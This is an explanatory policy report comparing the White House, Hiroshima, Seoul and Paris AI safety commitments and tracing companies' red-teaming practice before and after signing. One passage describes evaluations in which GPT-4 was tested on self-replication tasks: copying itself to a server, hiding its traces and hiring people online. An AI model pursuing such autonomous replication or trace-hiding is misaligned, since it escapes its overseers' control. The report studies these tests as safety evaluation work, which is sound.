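# Did the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul AI commitments ask companies for anything new?

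## The three sets of pledges and the charge that they changed nothing

The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul commitments are three sets of voluntary promises about artificial intelligence (AI) safety that governments sought from the companies building the most capable systems. The Biden administration announced the first set in July 2023. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, followed in October 2023 with a code of conduct from its "Hiroshima process". The United Kingdom and South Korea announced the third at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. All three concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, though each text defines the threshold differently.

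Critics said on the day of the White House announcement that the companies were promising to do what they already did. Officials partly conceded the point but said a common standard was worth having anyway. Much of the dispute depends on what a company was doing when it made a promise and what it did afterwards, which outsiders can at least partly check.

### Who promised what, and when

| Text | Date | Issued or announced by | Items | Companies that put their names to it |
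|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | United States | 8 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Same, later rounds | September 2023 | United States | 8 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| | July 2024 | United States | 8 | Apple |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | G7 | 11 | No signature list |
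| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | United Kingdom and South Korea | 8 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
| Same, later additions | February 2025 | United Kingdom | 8 | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) groups its eight commitments under safety, security and trust. For safety, the companies promised red-teaming, in which staff or outsiders try to make a model do harmful things in order to find its weaknesses, and promised to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. For security, they promised to guard their unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone who copies them has the model) and to reward outsiders who report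 flaws. For trust, they promised to mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them, report publicly on what each new model can and cannot do, research harms to society such as bias, and use AI on large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies helped draft the White House commitments. Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, reported for CNN that the text came out of months of back-and-forth between the White House and the companies, beginning with a meeting in May. Officials also consulted experts on AI safety and ethics from outside the industry. A company that helps write its own promise has a good chance of keeping out whatever it does not want to do, so this history lends some support to the later complaint that the pledges changed nothing, though it does not prove that any particular clause was weakened. The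 seven companies were also rivals of very different sizes. Claims Journal (2023) described Inflection, a Californian start-up, as the youngest and smallest, and its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, said that such competitors "wouldn't come together under other circumstances".

In September 2023 the White House announced that eight more companies had made the promises, and that it had consulted twenty other governments about them. The text for this round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same eight items but differs on which models they cover. Several of the new companies were in a different business from the original seven. Nvidia mainly designs chips, and Salesforce sells business software. Apple joined last, bringing the total to sixteen. The White House announced this in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, a fact sheet of 26 July 2024.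 Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that Apple signed after launching its own AI product, Apple Intelligence.

Governments wrote and published the Hiroshima code, and companies did not sign it. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders "call on" developers of advanced AI to commit to applying the code. The code, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, lists eleven actions as "voluntary guidance" that organisations "may endorse". Those organisations could be universities or public bodies as well as companies. A few passages say "organizations commit to", but the code lists no signatories.

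Inflection AI, for example, endorsed the Hiroshima code in a blog post, *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, in which it copied out the eleven actions and added "we support them all". It also wrote that the code built on the White House promises and extended them beyond the United States. "Signatory" is therefore a loose term for the Hiroshima code and can mean at most a company that publicly backed it. The nearest thing to a signing date is the day of the endorsement or, failing that, 30 October 2023.

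The Seoul commitments were again made by named companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists eight commitments under three outcomes. Most of them concern a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what it then does. A threshold is a level of model ability or risk that a company says will trigger safeguards or a halt. Each company was to publish its framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

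The paragraph before the numbered Seoul commitments matters for the charge that the pledges changed nothing. In it the companies affirm that they will implement "current best practices", and the eight practices listed match the White House list item for item, often word for word. The White House had presented the same practices as a step forward only ten months earlier. Nine of the sixteen companies had already promised them in Washington, so the paragraph added little for those nine. The other seven had not: G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, xAI and Zhipu. Calling the practices "best" also doesn't imply that most firms already followed them.

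The UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), acknowledged that the central demand was not new for some companies. Companies were to publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already", and in the same release Anna Makanju of OpenAI pointed to the Preparedness Framework her company had adopted the year before. The list of companies later grew to twenty. The government's page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dates the additions to 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) reported that they raised the number of Chinese companies from one to three.

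### What legal force the promises had

None of the three texts was law. In the July 2023 commitments, which are labelled voluntary, the companies say they intend the promises to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would "use every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce them. Michigan Public's report of the interview, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), added that there was no exact outline of how the White House could hold a company to account. Other officials acknowledged to CNN that no enforcement mechanism existed.

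The G7 went no further. Its members promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, did not open a reporting tool for the code until February 2025, more than a year later. The Seoul text also calls its contents "voluntary commitments". It has no sanctions, but companies agreed to publish a document by a known date, which makes up for this a little because outsiders can see whether each company has done so.

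Oddly, the voluntary promises lasted because they had no legal force. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which was binding on federal agencies, but as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody undid the promises.

### The charge as critics first made it

On the day of the July announcement, The New York Times reported that, in the view of experts, the companies' practices already reflected the commitments. The story, which also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, called the agreed rules "largely the lowest common denominator" and said that every company could interpret them differently. A text is a lowest common denominator if every signatory already meets it or can accept it without giving anything up.

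The story's example was security. The companies had promised strict protection for the data and code behind their language models, but the promise did not say what strict meant, and the companies "would have an interest in protecting their intellectual property anyway". This complaint differs slightly from the one about existing practice. A company with poor security in July 2023 might have had good security a year later purely because it feared thieves and competitors, and not because of the promise.

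Others said much the same that summer. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, told VOA that the companies already did many of the things on the list, "so it's not clear that this agreement really shifts much of their behavior". The law firm Slaughter and May, summing up the sceptical reaction, noted that the companies would already red-team their models before release and that the commitment did not say what the testing would involve or who would do it. Several companies also already published some information about their models while withholding other information, and the firm asked whether the promise would make them release more than they were happy to.

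In a short item, *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, the AI education company DeepLearning.AI judged most of the commitments "relatively easy to fulfill". It reported that many established companies already used independent parties to test for safety and security, and that some published papers on the risks of their research. It made an exception for watermarking AI-made content.

These were quick judgements. The Times did not name the experts behind its central claim, and none of these pieces compared a particular company's record with a particular clause. They also use words like "many", "most" and "some", which allow for exceptions that only DeepLearning.AI tried to identify. The pieces show that informed people found the list familiar, but not that all seven companies did all eight things.

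Two other criticisms from the same week are easy to confuse with this one. James Steyer, who heads the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media, told CNN that technology companies offer "a lot of lip service" and then put profit first. He was predicting that companies would break their promises, which they could hardly do if the promises only described what they did anyway. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, worried in the NPR report that established firms could shape such rules to their own benefit while newcomers had no say. If he is right, the rules burden some firms, because a standard that every firm already meets gives nobody an advantage.

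### The case for the promises

According to Diamond, White House officials acknowledged that some of the companies had already put some of the commitments into effect, but argued that the list as a whole would raise standards. Good Morning America's *Biden White House, tech companies launch new safeguards around emerging AI technology* (2023) quotes the White House making a stronger claim, that the steps were "pushing the envelope on what companies are doing".

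The most concrete support for that claim concerns outside testers. Diamond reported that most of the seven companies already ran internal red-teaming, but that they had never all committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release. This describes a new joint commitment, not necessarily a new practice, since a company may well have used outside testers without promising to. Still, it identifies a specific pledge and what was new about it, which the phrase "raising the standards" does not.

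A broader argument is that the promises set a minimum standard. A rule that the best companies already follow can still bind weaker companies and those that arrive later. Officials said in July 2023 that they expected others to join, and nine had by the end of July 2024. Seamans noted at the time, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House*, that Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were absent. Apple accepted the White House list in 2024, and xAI accepted its near-copy at Seoul. Makanju defended the Seoul text as a way to spread practices that her own company had already adopted. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected it to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. On this view the list should be full of familiar practices, because an untried practice makes a poor minimum standard. But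 the argument needs evidence that companies below the standard went on to meet it, and their signatures don't show that.

Officials also defended the promises as a route to law. The July text calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of AI policy, described them as "a bridge to where we need to go". Reed thought outside testing in particular might prepare the way for testing by a government regulator. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding rules.

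This defence could hold even if the promises changed no company's conduct in 2023, because they could still have given legislators a text to start from. But they might also have hindered legislation. The Times suggested that the companies were partly trying to forestall or shape legislation by policing themselves, and Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, left open whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

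### What would count as asking for something new

Critics and officials were often talking about different companies, so both could be right. Suppose five firms pledge only to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and two of them already do. The pledge would require something new only from the other three.

A firm's *practice at signing* is what it verifiably does on the day it makes a promise, and it is the baseline for every later comparison. For A and B, the clause is *codification* because it turns an existing practice into a public promise without changing the practice. C, D and E would have to change what they do to satisfy the clause, so for them it is a *new demand*. A reporter who calls A and B will write that the pledge is empty, while an official thinking of C, D and E will say that it raises standards, and both will have the facts right.

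Firms A and B are *leaders* on testing and the other three are *laggards*. Each label applies to only one practice. Firm A might test its models thoroughly but store their weights carelessly, making it a leader on the testing clause and a laggard on a security clause. Sometimes neither label fits a firm on a given clause. Wang and colleagues observe, for example, that a promise to protect model weights seems out of place for a company that largely does not develop models.

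Small changes in wording can change which firms face a new demand. If the clause required *outside* testers, and A and B had only ever tested in-house, it would be a new demand for all five. If it only required firms to "take testing seriously", all five could claim to comply the next day, and the clause would be a lowest common denominator.

Now suppose that a year later all five firms test their models. Of the three that are new to testing, only Firm C acted because of the pledge. Firm D had hired its testers before it signed, and Firm E began because a large customer insisted. *Additionality* is the part of a later change that would not have happened without the pledge, and here it is one firm out of five. Developers that did not sign can serve as a *comparison group* to help estimate it. If a sixth firm that never signed also started testing that year, the whole industry may have been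 moving toward testing anyway. Firm B may also have kept tests it would otherwise have dropped to save money, because it had promised in public. A before-and-after comparison would not show that effect.

We know the invented firms' reasons, but real companies rarely disclose theirs, and the White House created no mechanism to monitor what its signatories did. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what they did. The White House commitments included no such report, so each company's baseline has to come from what it had made public by the day it signed.

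## What the wording obliged companies to do

Whether a commitment asked a company for anything new depends on what the company was already doing when it signed and on the wording of the clause. A clause can make a new demand only if it applies to something the company makes or does, requires the company to act, and can be broken. The White House commitments used firm verbs but excluded every model then on the market. The Hiroshima code could cover existing models, though it mostly offered advice.

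### Which models the promises covered

The July 2023 White House text begins by limiting any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. Those commitments therefore covered no model that the public could use on the day of the signing.

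The press fact sheet says the companies commit to testing "their AI systems before their release", without mentioning that the promises cover only some systems. CNAS reprinted it with comments from its researchers. One of them, Tim Fist, pointed out that the promises did not cover systems as capable as GPT-4 or less capable. He thought they probably left out narrow systems too.

Lawyers read the clause the same way. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a client note from the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the promises as forward-looking and limited to the next generation of models. According to *Busy Week in AI* (2023), a note from the law firm Proskauer, the promises reflect current safety practices but cover only models stronger than the current ones. If both points are right, a leading company was codifying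 its existing practice by promising to do for its next model what it had done for its last one. The baseline and the duty would then concern different models, so a fair comparison would have to be between how a company treated its last model before signing and how it treated the first model the promises covered.

Clauses that mention no particular model, such as those on joining an industry forum or supporting education, applied at once. The commitments could also already cover an unreleased model if it was powerful enough. This matters for the security clause, which covers only unreleased weights.

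For the eight companies that joined in September 2023, the White House commitments covered any model stronger than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The earlier threshold was the industry's best model. A company's own best model can't be stronger than that, so the new threshold covered everything the old one did. Any additional models it covered came from companies behind the frontier.

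Suppose the strongest model on the market scores 100 on some overall measure and belongs to a company that already hires independent experts to test its models. A second company, which lags on outside testing, has a best model that scores 60. If the first company releases a model that scores 110, both versions cover it, and the company can keep doing what it already does. If the second releases one that scores 80, it can skip outside testing without breaking its commitment under the July version, but not under the September version. The July version therefore exempted companies that lagged on testing in just the case where the clause would have required something new of them, provided that their models were also weaker. They might not be, since a company can build the strongest model and test it badly.

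The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, a company behind the frontier is covered once it releases a model that passes that month's frontier, which might take a year in this industry. If it means the frontier on the day of each release, a company that always stays a step behind never has a covered model. The list of named models suggests the fixed date, but the text doesn't settle it.

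When the White House widened the scope of the commitments, it also loosened some of them. In July the companies had promised to give significant attention to a list of dangers when testing, including weapons, hacking and self-copying. In September this promise applied only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The passages on red-teaming and information sharing also gained a condition about privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations". Companies negotiate their own contracts, so they partly control that last condition.

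The duty to mark AI-made content also covers only sound and images, not text. Ee and O'Brien noticed that the announcement referred to AI-generated content in general. Caleb Withers of CNAS called the omission of text a missed opportunity, because the most powerful systems of the time mostly produced text. Wang and colleagues, who scored the sixteen signatories on their public record up to the end of 2024, found that only eight developed models that produced sound or images, so many of the others satisfied the clause "vacuously".

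The security clause covers theft and leaks, so a company that chooses to publish its weights doesn't break it. According to the fact sheet, companies would release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of CNAS called this line "a gaping hole" because outsiders can strip the safeguards from a published model.

The G7's Hiroshima code applies to "the most advanced AI systems" at every stage of their life, but it names no examples and sets no threshold. A product already on sale in October 2023 could therefore be in scope, which was impossible under either White House version. But without a clear definition, a company some way behind the leaders could decide that its systems were not among the most advanced, and nobody could prove it wrong.

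The Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy of the text, cover general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The word "match" means that the best existing models are included. On a literal reading, though, a company whose models fall short has no frontier model and so nothing to assess. Of the four wordings, only the White House's September version clearly covered the next model of a company far behind. The Seoul duty to publish a safety framework probably applied to such companies anyway, since the UK government announced that the companies "will each publish" one.

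### How firm the verbs were

The table below sorts sentences whose subject is the company (or "organisation" or "developer") in the numbered items of each text, excluding headings and preambles. A sentence counts as a promise if its main verb is "commit", "will", "agree" or "pledge", as advice if it is "should" or "are expected to", and as encouragement if it is "are encouraged to". In the Seoul text, each instruction that follows the words "They will" counts as one promise. Six sentences in the White House text are not counted because companies only "understand", "recognize" or "acknowledge" something in them. The last row counts uses of "as appropriate", "where appropriate" and close variants anywhere in the same passages.

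| | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Advice | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Encouragement | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| "As appropriate" and variants | 2 | 14 | 4 |

By this count the White House text is the firmest of the three, but the count somewhat overstates its firmness, because the firm verb "commit" is often followed by a weak one. Companies commit to "advancing" research and "supporting" initiatives, and in one case they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The heading on information is "Work toward information sharing", which a company can do for years without sharing anything. The firmest duty under that heading is to set up or join a forum, which "can facilitate" the sharing. Roughly half of the fifteen promises describe effort, and the rest name something a company either has or lacks, such as a reward scheme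 for people who report flaws or a tool for recognising its own images.

The Hiroshima code uses "commit" in four sentences. These commit organisations to devote attention to a list of risks "as appropriate", work with others to reduce those risks, do research and invest in tools. For more concrete measures, the code mostly uses "should" or "are encouraged to". Even the four commitments bind only organisations that have endorsed the code.

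The Seoul commitments are worded almost as firmly as the White House ones. On the wording alone, their largest addition is a promise to hold a model back. Ee and O'Brien had observed that the White House commitments didn't explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger in testing, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking its word. At Seoul, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The Hiroshima code also has a passage against dangerous systems, but it is in the preamble and uses "should not".

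### What would count as breaking a promise

Nobody can enforce a voluntary promise directly, but Proskauer suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, might investigate a company that falsely claimed to comply. Such a claim can be false only if some conduct would break the promise, and for several clauses that conduct is hard to describe because the standard is the company's own behaviour.

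The clause on weights is the clearest case. Companies promised the White House that they would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, with a programme for detecting insider threats "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". This requires a company to protect its weights only as well as it already protects its other secrets, however well or badly that is. It is a new demand only for a company that guards its weights less well than, say, its source code. The weights must also be stored in an "appropriately secure environment", but the text gives no test of what is appropriate. The limit on access does set a standard that doesn't depend on the company's existing practice. Only people whose jobs require it may have access to the weights, so a company that lets every engineer copy them is plainly in breach.

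The watermarking clause covers systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", so a company may keep releasing image generators without a watermark until it has finished developing one. The company also agreed to develop a watermark or a similar mechanism, but the clause sets no deadline, so an outsider who thought progress was slow could not show that the company was late.

A company could fail to meet some of the White House commitments. Companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release in scope, covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. A company that releases such a model with no report has broken its promise. However, companies need to disclose tests for dangerous abilities only as far as is "responsible", and the commitment sets no deadline for the report. Companies also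 promised to encourage the reporting of flaws, and a company breaks that promise if it neither offers a bounty, contest or prize nor extends an existing bounty programme to its AI systems.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the vague wording matters. They found that the commitments lack "decidable criteria". They took thirty indicators word for word from the White House text and had to write their own rules for when a company met each one. Two of the researchers then independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about three in four, and named ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement. Uneven company documents also caused some of the disagreement, so the disagreement rate overstates the problem with the wording.

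The scorers found the item on research into harms to society particularly difficult. It includes a promise to protect children, and they gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step, even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. That was a defensible way to score such a clause, but any large company can cite at least one such step.

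By contrast, the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework had a fixed deadline, the French summit of February 2025, so a company could clearly fail to meet it. This was new only for companies without a framework, as the UK government acknowledged in its announcement, although the commitments themselves do not make that distinction.

The Seoul text could require a company to revise even an existing framework if it lacked any of the required elements. In the copy kept by AGORA, companies are to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they chose them and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. A note adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

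The commitments on the framework's contents are much harder to break, because each company sets its own thresholds, with some input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The promise to hold a model back is therefore only as strict as the thresholds the company chooses. A company may also change its approach if it publicly explains the change. It has to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing its risks, but a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

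### What the Hiroshima code took from Washington

All eight White House items have a counterpart among the Hiroshima code's eleven actions, and in places the wording is nearly identical. The Hiroshima code almost certainly borrowed from the White House document, which was published three months earlier and included a promise to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". The G7 governments, including the United States, reused many of the nouns with different verbs.

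| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | companies "will ensure that they give significant attention" to how systems can "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | organisations "commit to devote attention", "as appropriate", to how systems can "enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" |
| Self-copying | models that "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" |
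| Rewards for reporting flaws | companies "commit to establishing" "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | organisations "are encouraged to consider, for example, facilitating" reports through "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" |
| Shared standards | companies "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" | organisations "should establish or join mechanisms" |
| Labels on AI-made media | "an identifier of the service or model that created the content" | "an identifier of the service or model that created the content" |
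| Tools to recognise a company's own output | companies "will also develop tools or APIs" | organisations "should also endeavor to develop tools or APIs" |

The API in the last row is an interface that lets other programs use a service. The standard for insider threats, which is defined by a company's own practices, was also carried over, with the phrase "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets" unchanged.

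The passages that the Hiroshima code shares with the White House commitments could add little for the seven companies that had signed in July, because they had already promised the same practices, usually in stronger terms. The code did widen the scope, since it could cover systems already on the market and a few of its lists are longer. For instance, it includes models training other models as a danger, which the White House list does not. The code also has actions with no White House counterpart, such as those on data and personal information, and even the borrowed actions might have been new to an organisation outside the seven. But counting an endorsement of the code as a separate set of promises would count much of the White House set twice.

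### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a fourth text of this kind, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It names the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories, six governments and ten companies, and notes that the text remains open to others. Five of the companies, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had also signed at Seoul. The other five were Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, with Sakana AI missing.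 Google and Meta, which had signed in Washington and at Seoul, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China.

The Paris promises cover "frontier models", which the text never defines, so a signatory with smaller or more specialised models can't tell from the wording whether they apply to it. The developers' duties also extend to training and internal use, so a company could have obligations for a model it never releases. This matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023 because the leading developers now hold stronger models than the ones they sell.

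The verbs vary in strength. In the version published by the Dutch government, developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", which largely repeats what the White House signatories had promised three years earlier. They also commit to support evaluation by independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The last phrase comes close to limiting the promise to current practice, because a company can point to whatever it already arranges with outside testers. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk of safeguards being removed from models with published weights. They "recognize the importance" of having rules on continuous risk management and internal red-teaming.

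A general passage, which covers governments and researchers as well as companies, is stronger. It commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with independent evaluation and without the qualifiers. But the standards are those that national authorities have "established or recognized", so the promise applies only where such standards exist, and companies there may have to comply anyway.

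The most novel promise is that developers will have fail-safe mechanisms that can stop model operations "within their control", during training and internal use as well as after release. None of the three earlier texts contains such a duty. A developer with no means of halting its own training run would be in breach, but such a developer is hard to imagine, and the examples of a sufficient mechanism include mere "restrictions". The words "within their control" also exclude copies downloaded by others, which the developer could not switch off.

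*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French AI safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth, and notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. They also set no dates. The French and Dutch versions list "verification" among the results that the signatories want immediately, but the Prime Minister of Canada's version omits the word, so the published texts differ on whether checking compliance is urgent. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository for sharing them, which would be a new demand for any company that now reports in its own way. But the text does not assign anyone to write the format, and until it exists, a company that publishes nothing in it has not broken its promise.

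## Testing models before release and sharing the findings

The critics of July 2023 were on firm ground with red-teaming, because several of the companies had already told the public that they did it. But the White House text asked for more than testing. Companies promised to red-team every major new model in scope with their own staff and with independent experts. When they designed the tests, they were to give significant attention to five subjects:

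- biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and whether a model makes them easier to develop or obtain
- hacking, including whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software
- what a model can do once someone connects it to tools and other systems, including physical equipment
- self-replication, meaning a model's ability to make copies of itself
- harms to society such as bias and discrimination

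A company can keep part of this promise and break the rest. It might test its models using only its own employees, or hire outsiders but have them look only for offensive language. Testing at all, using outsiders and covering the whole list therefore each need a separate baseline.

### What the seven companies did before they signed

OpenAI left the fullest record of this testing. In August 2022 it began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 for weaknesses. More than fifty took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in March 2023. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity and fairness. OpenAI also ran its own adversarial tests on the version it was about to launch.

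The weapons testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sped up their research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy, but it was more likely to be vague or wrong when asked for multi-step instructions. Outside security specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. To test tool use, one expert connected the model to a literature search, a molecule database, a supplier check and a program for planning chemical syntheses. The model used these tools to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI warned that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Testers also found social biases and stereotypes.

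To test whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ARC combined GPT-4 with a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested it on tasks that a system would need to master to keep running on its own, such as installing another language model on a new server, hiding its traces and hiring people online for small jobs. ARC found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources.

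OpenAI and outsiders had thus tested something under all five headings four months before the White House announcement, so for OpenAI the clause put existing practice in writing. But ARC never had the final version of GPT-4, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. Nor could ARC fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a task to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. OpenAI conceded that a reliable judgement would require both the final version and fine-tuning. The White House promise did not fix this weakness, since it does not specify which version of a model outsiders must see. Ee and O'Brien noted at the time that experts might get only earlier versions that would change again before release.

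Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), which announced the model ten days before the signing, describes an internal evaluation that scored models on a large set of harmful prompts, using an automated test and regular manual checks. Claude 2 was twice as good at giving harmless answers as Claude 1.3. The announcement names no outside testers, but Anthropic had been using some. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published five days after the signing, reports that the company had spent more than 150 hours over the previous six months working with biosecurity experts. The experts probed a model for help with biological weapons through a special interface that lacked the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools.

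A report published after a promise is weaker evidence of what a company was already doing than one published before it, because a company that has made a promise has a reason to describe its past work in the promise's terms. Here there is little doubt that the work began before the promise, since almost all of the six months fell before the signing. Anthropic also wrote that it had been pleased to "advocate for" the commitments. A company has an interest in advocating a clause it already meets, although it may also believe in the practice.

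There is less evidence that Anthropic tested for the rest of the list. It called its biology work a test project for a method it hoped to use on other subjects. ARC Evals, the part of ARC that tested models for self-replication, wrote soon after the signing that it had public partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic had probably let outsiders examine that risk too. Anthropic reported no tests of hacking, tool use or bias in its two posts, and it is unclear whether it ran any.

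Meta released its Llama 2 models three days before the signing. More than 350 people red-teamed them, according to Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023). The testers were employees, contract workers and outside vendors, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. Meta tracked how many prompts per person per hour drew a response that broke its rules. Over several rounds of testing across several months, that rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 on the smallest model. Meta also tested whether the models could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but reported only in half a sentence that the findings were marginal and had been mitigated. The paper's list of the testers' specialisms, which may be incomplete, doesn't include biology or chemistry.

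Meta already red-teamed its models, but its account of that work mentions neither self-replication nor dangers from tool use, so covering the whole list was a new demand. It is less clear whether Meta already used independent experts. A paid vendor comes from outside the company, but the White House text does not define an "independent domain expert", and the paper does not identify which specialists were employees.

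The public evidence for Google is slight. *PaperGuide* (2026), a paper about AI agents that read research, reproduces the abstract of Google's technical report on PaLM 2. The abstract mentions stable performance on "a suite of responsible AI evaluations" and control over toxic language. It doesn't mention weapons or outside testers, but abstracts leave most things out, so this doesn't show that Google did no testing of that kind. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2023 Google document about a company-wide red team that tries different kinds of attack, but they give only the year, so we can't tell whether it came before 21 July.

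It is even harder to establish what Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection were doing before the commitments. CNN reported that most of the seven companies already ran internal red-teaming, and these three may well be among them. However, the documents that Wang and colleagues cite for Microsoft's and Amazon's red teams date from 2024. For Inflection, they cite 2023 documents that mention an internal safety team and outside experts but give few details.

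| Company | Testing before 21 July 2023 | Outsiders | Listed risks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | More than 50 experts, and ARC | All five |
| Anthropic | Yes | Biosecurity experts, and ARC Evals | Biology; probably self-replication |
| Meta | Yes | Outside vendors | Weapons, hacking, bias |
| Google | Yes | Not established | Toxic language; others not established |
| Amazon, Inflection, Microsoft | Probably most | Not established | Not established |

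The leading companies were testing their models before they promised to, as critics said, but the practice was new. OpenAI's programme for GPT-4 was less than a year old, and Anthropic's biology project was about six months old. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study based on 28 interviews with people who attack language models, calls red-teaming these models a new practice and notes that formal teams for it "barely existed" at the time of the research. Companies can drop a new and expensive routine more easily than an old one, so a public promise to continue it may have had some value even in their case.

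### Testing after the promise

By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found public evidence of adequate internal red-teaming at seven of the sixteen signatories and of external red-teaming at eight. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering every listed risk. The results for the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were as follows.

| Company | Internal | External | Whole list | Main gap in the list |
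|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | Self-replication, tool use |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Tool use |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Full range not covered |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Self-replication, tool use |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Self-replication |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

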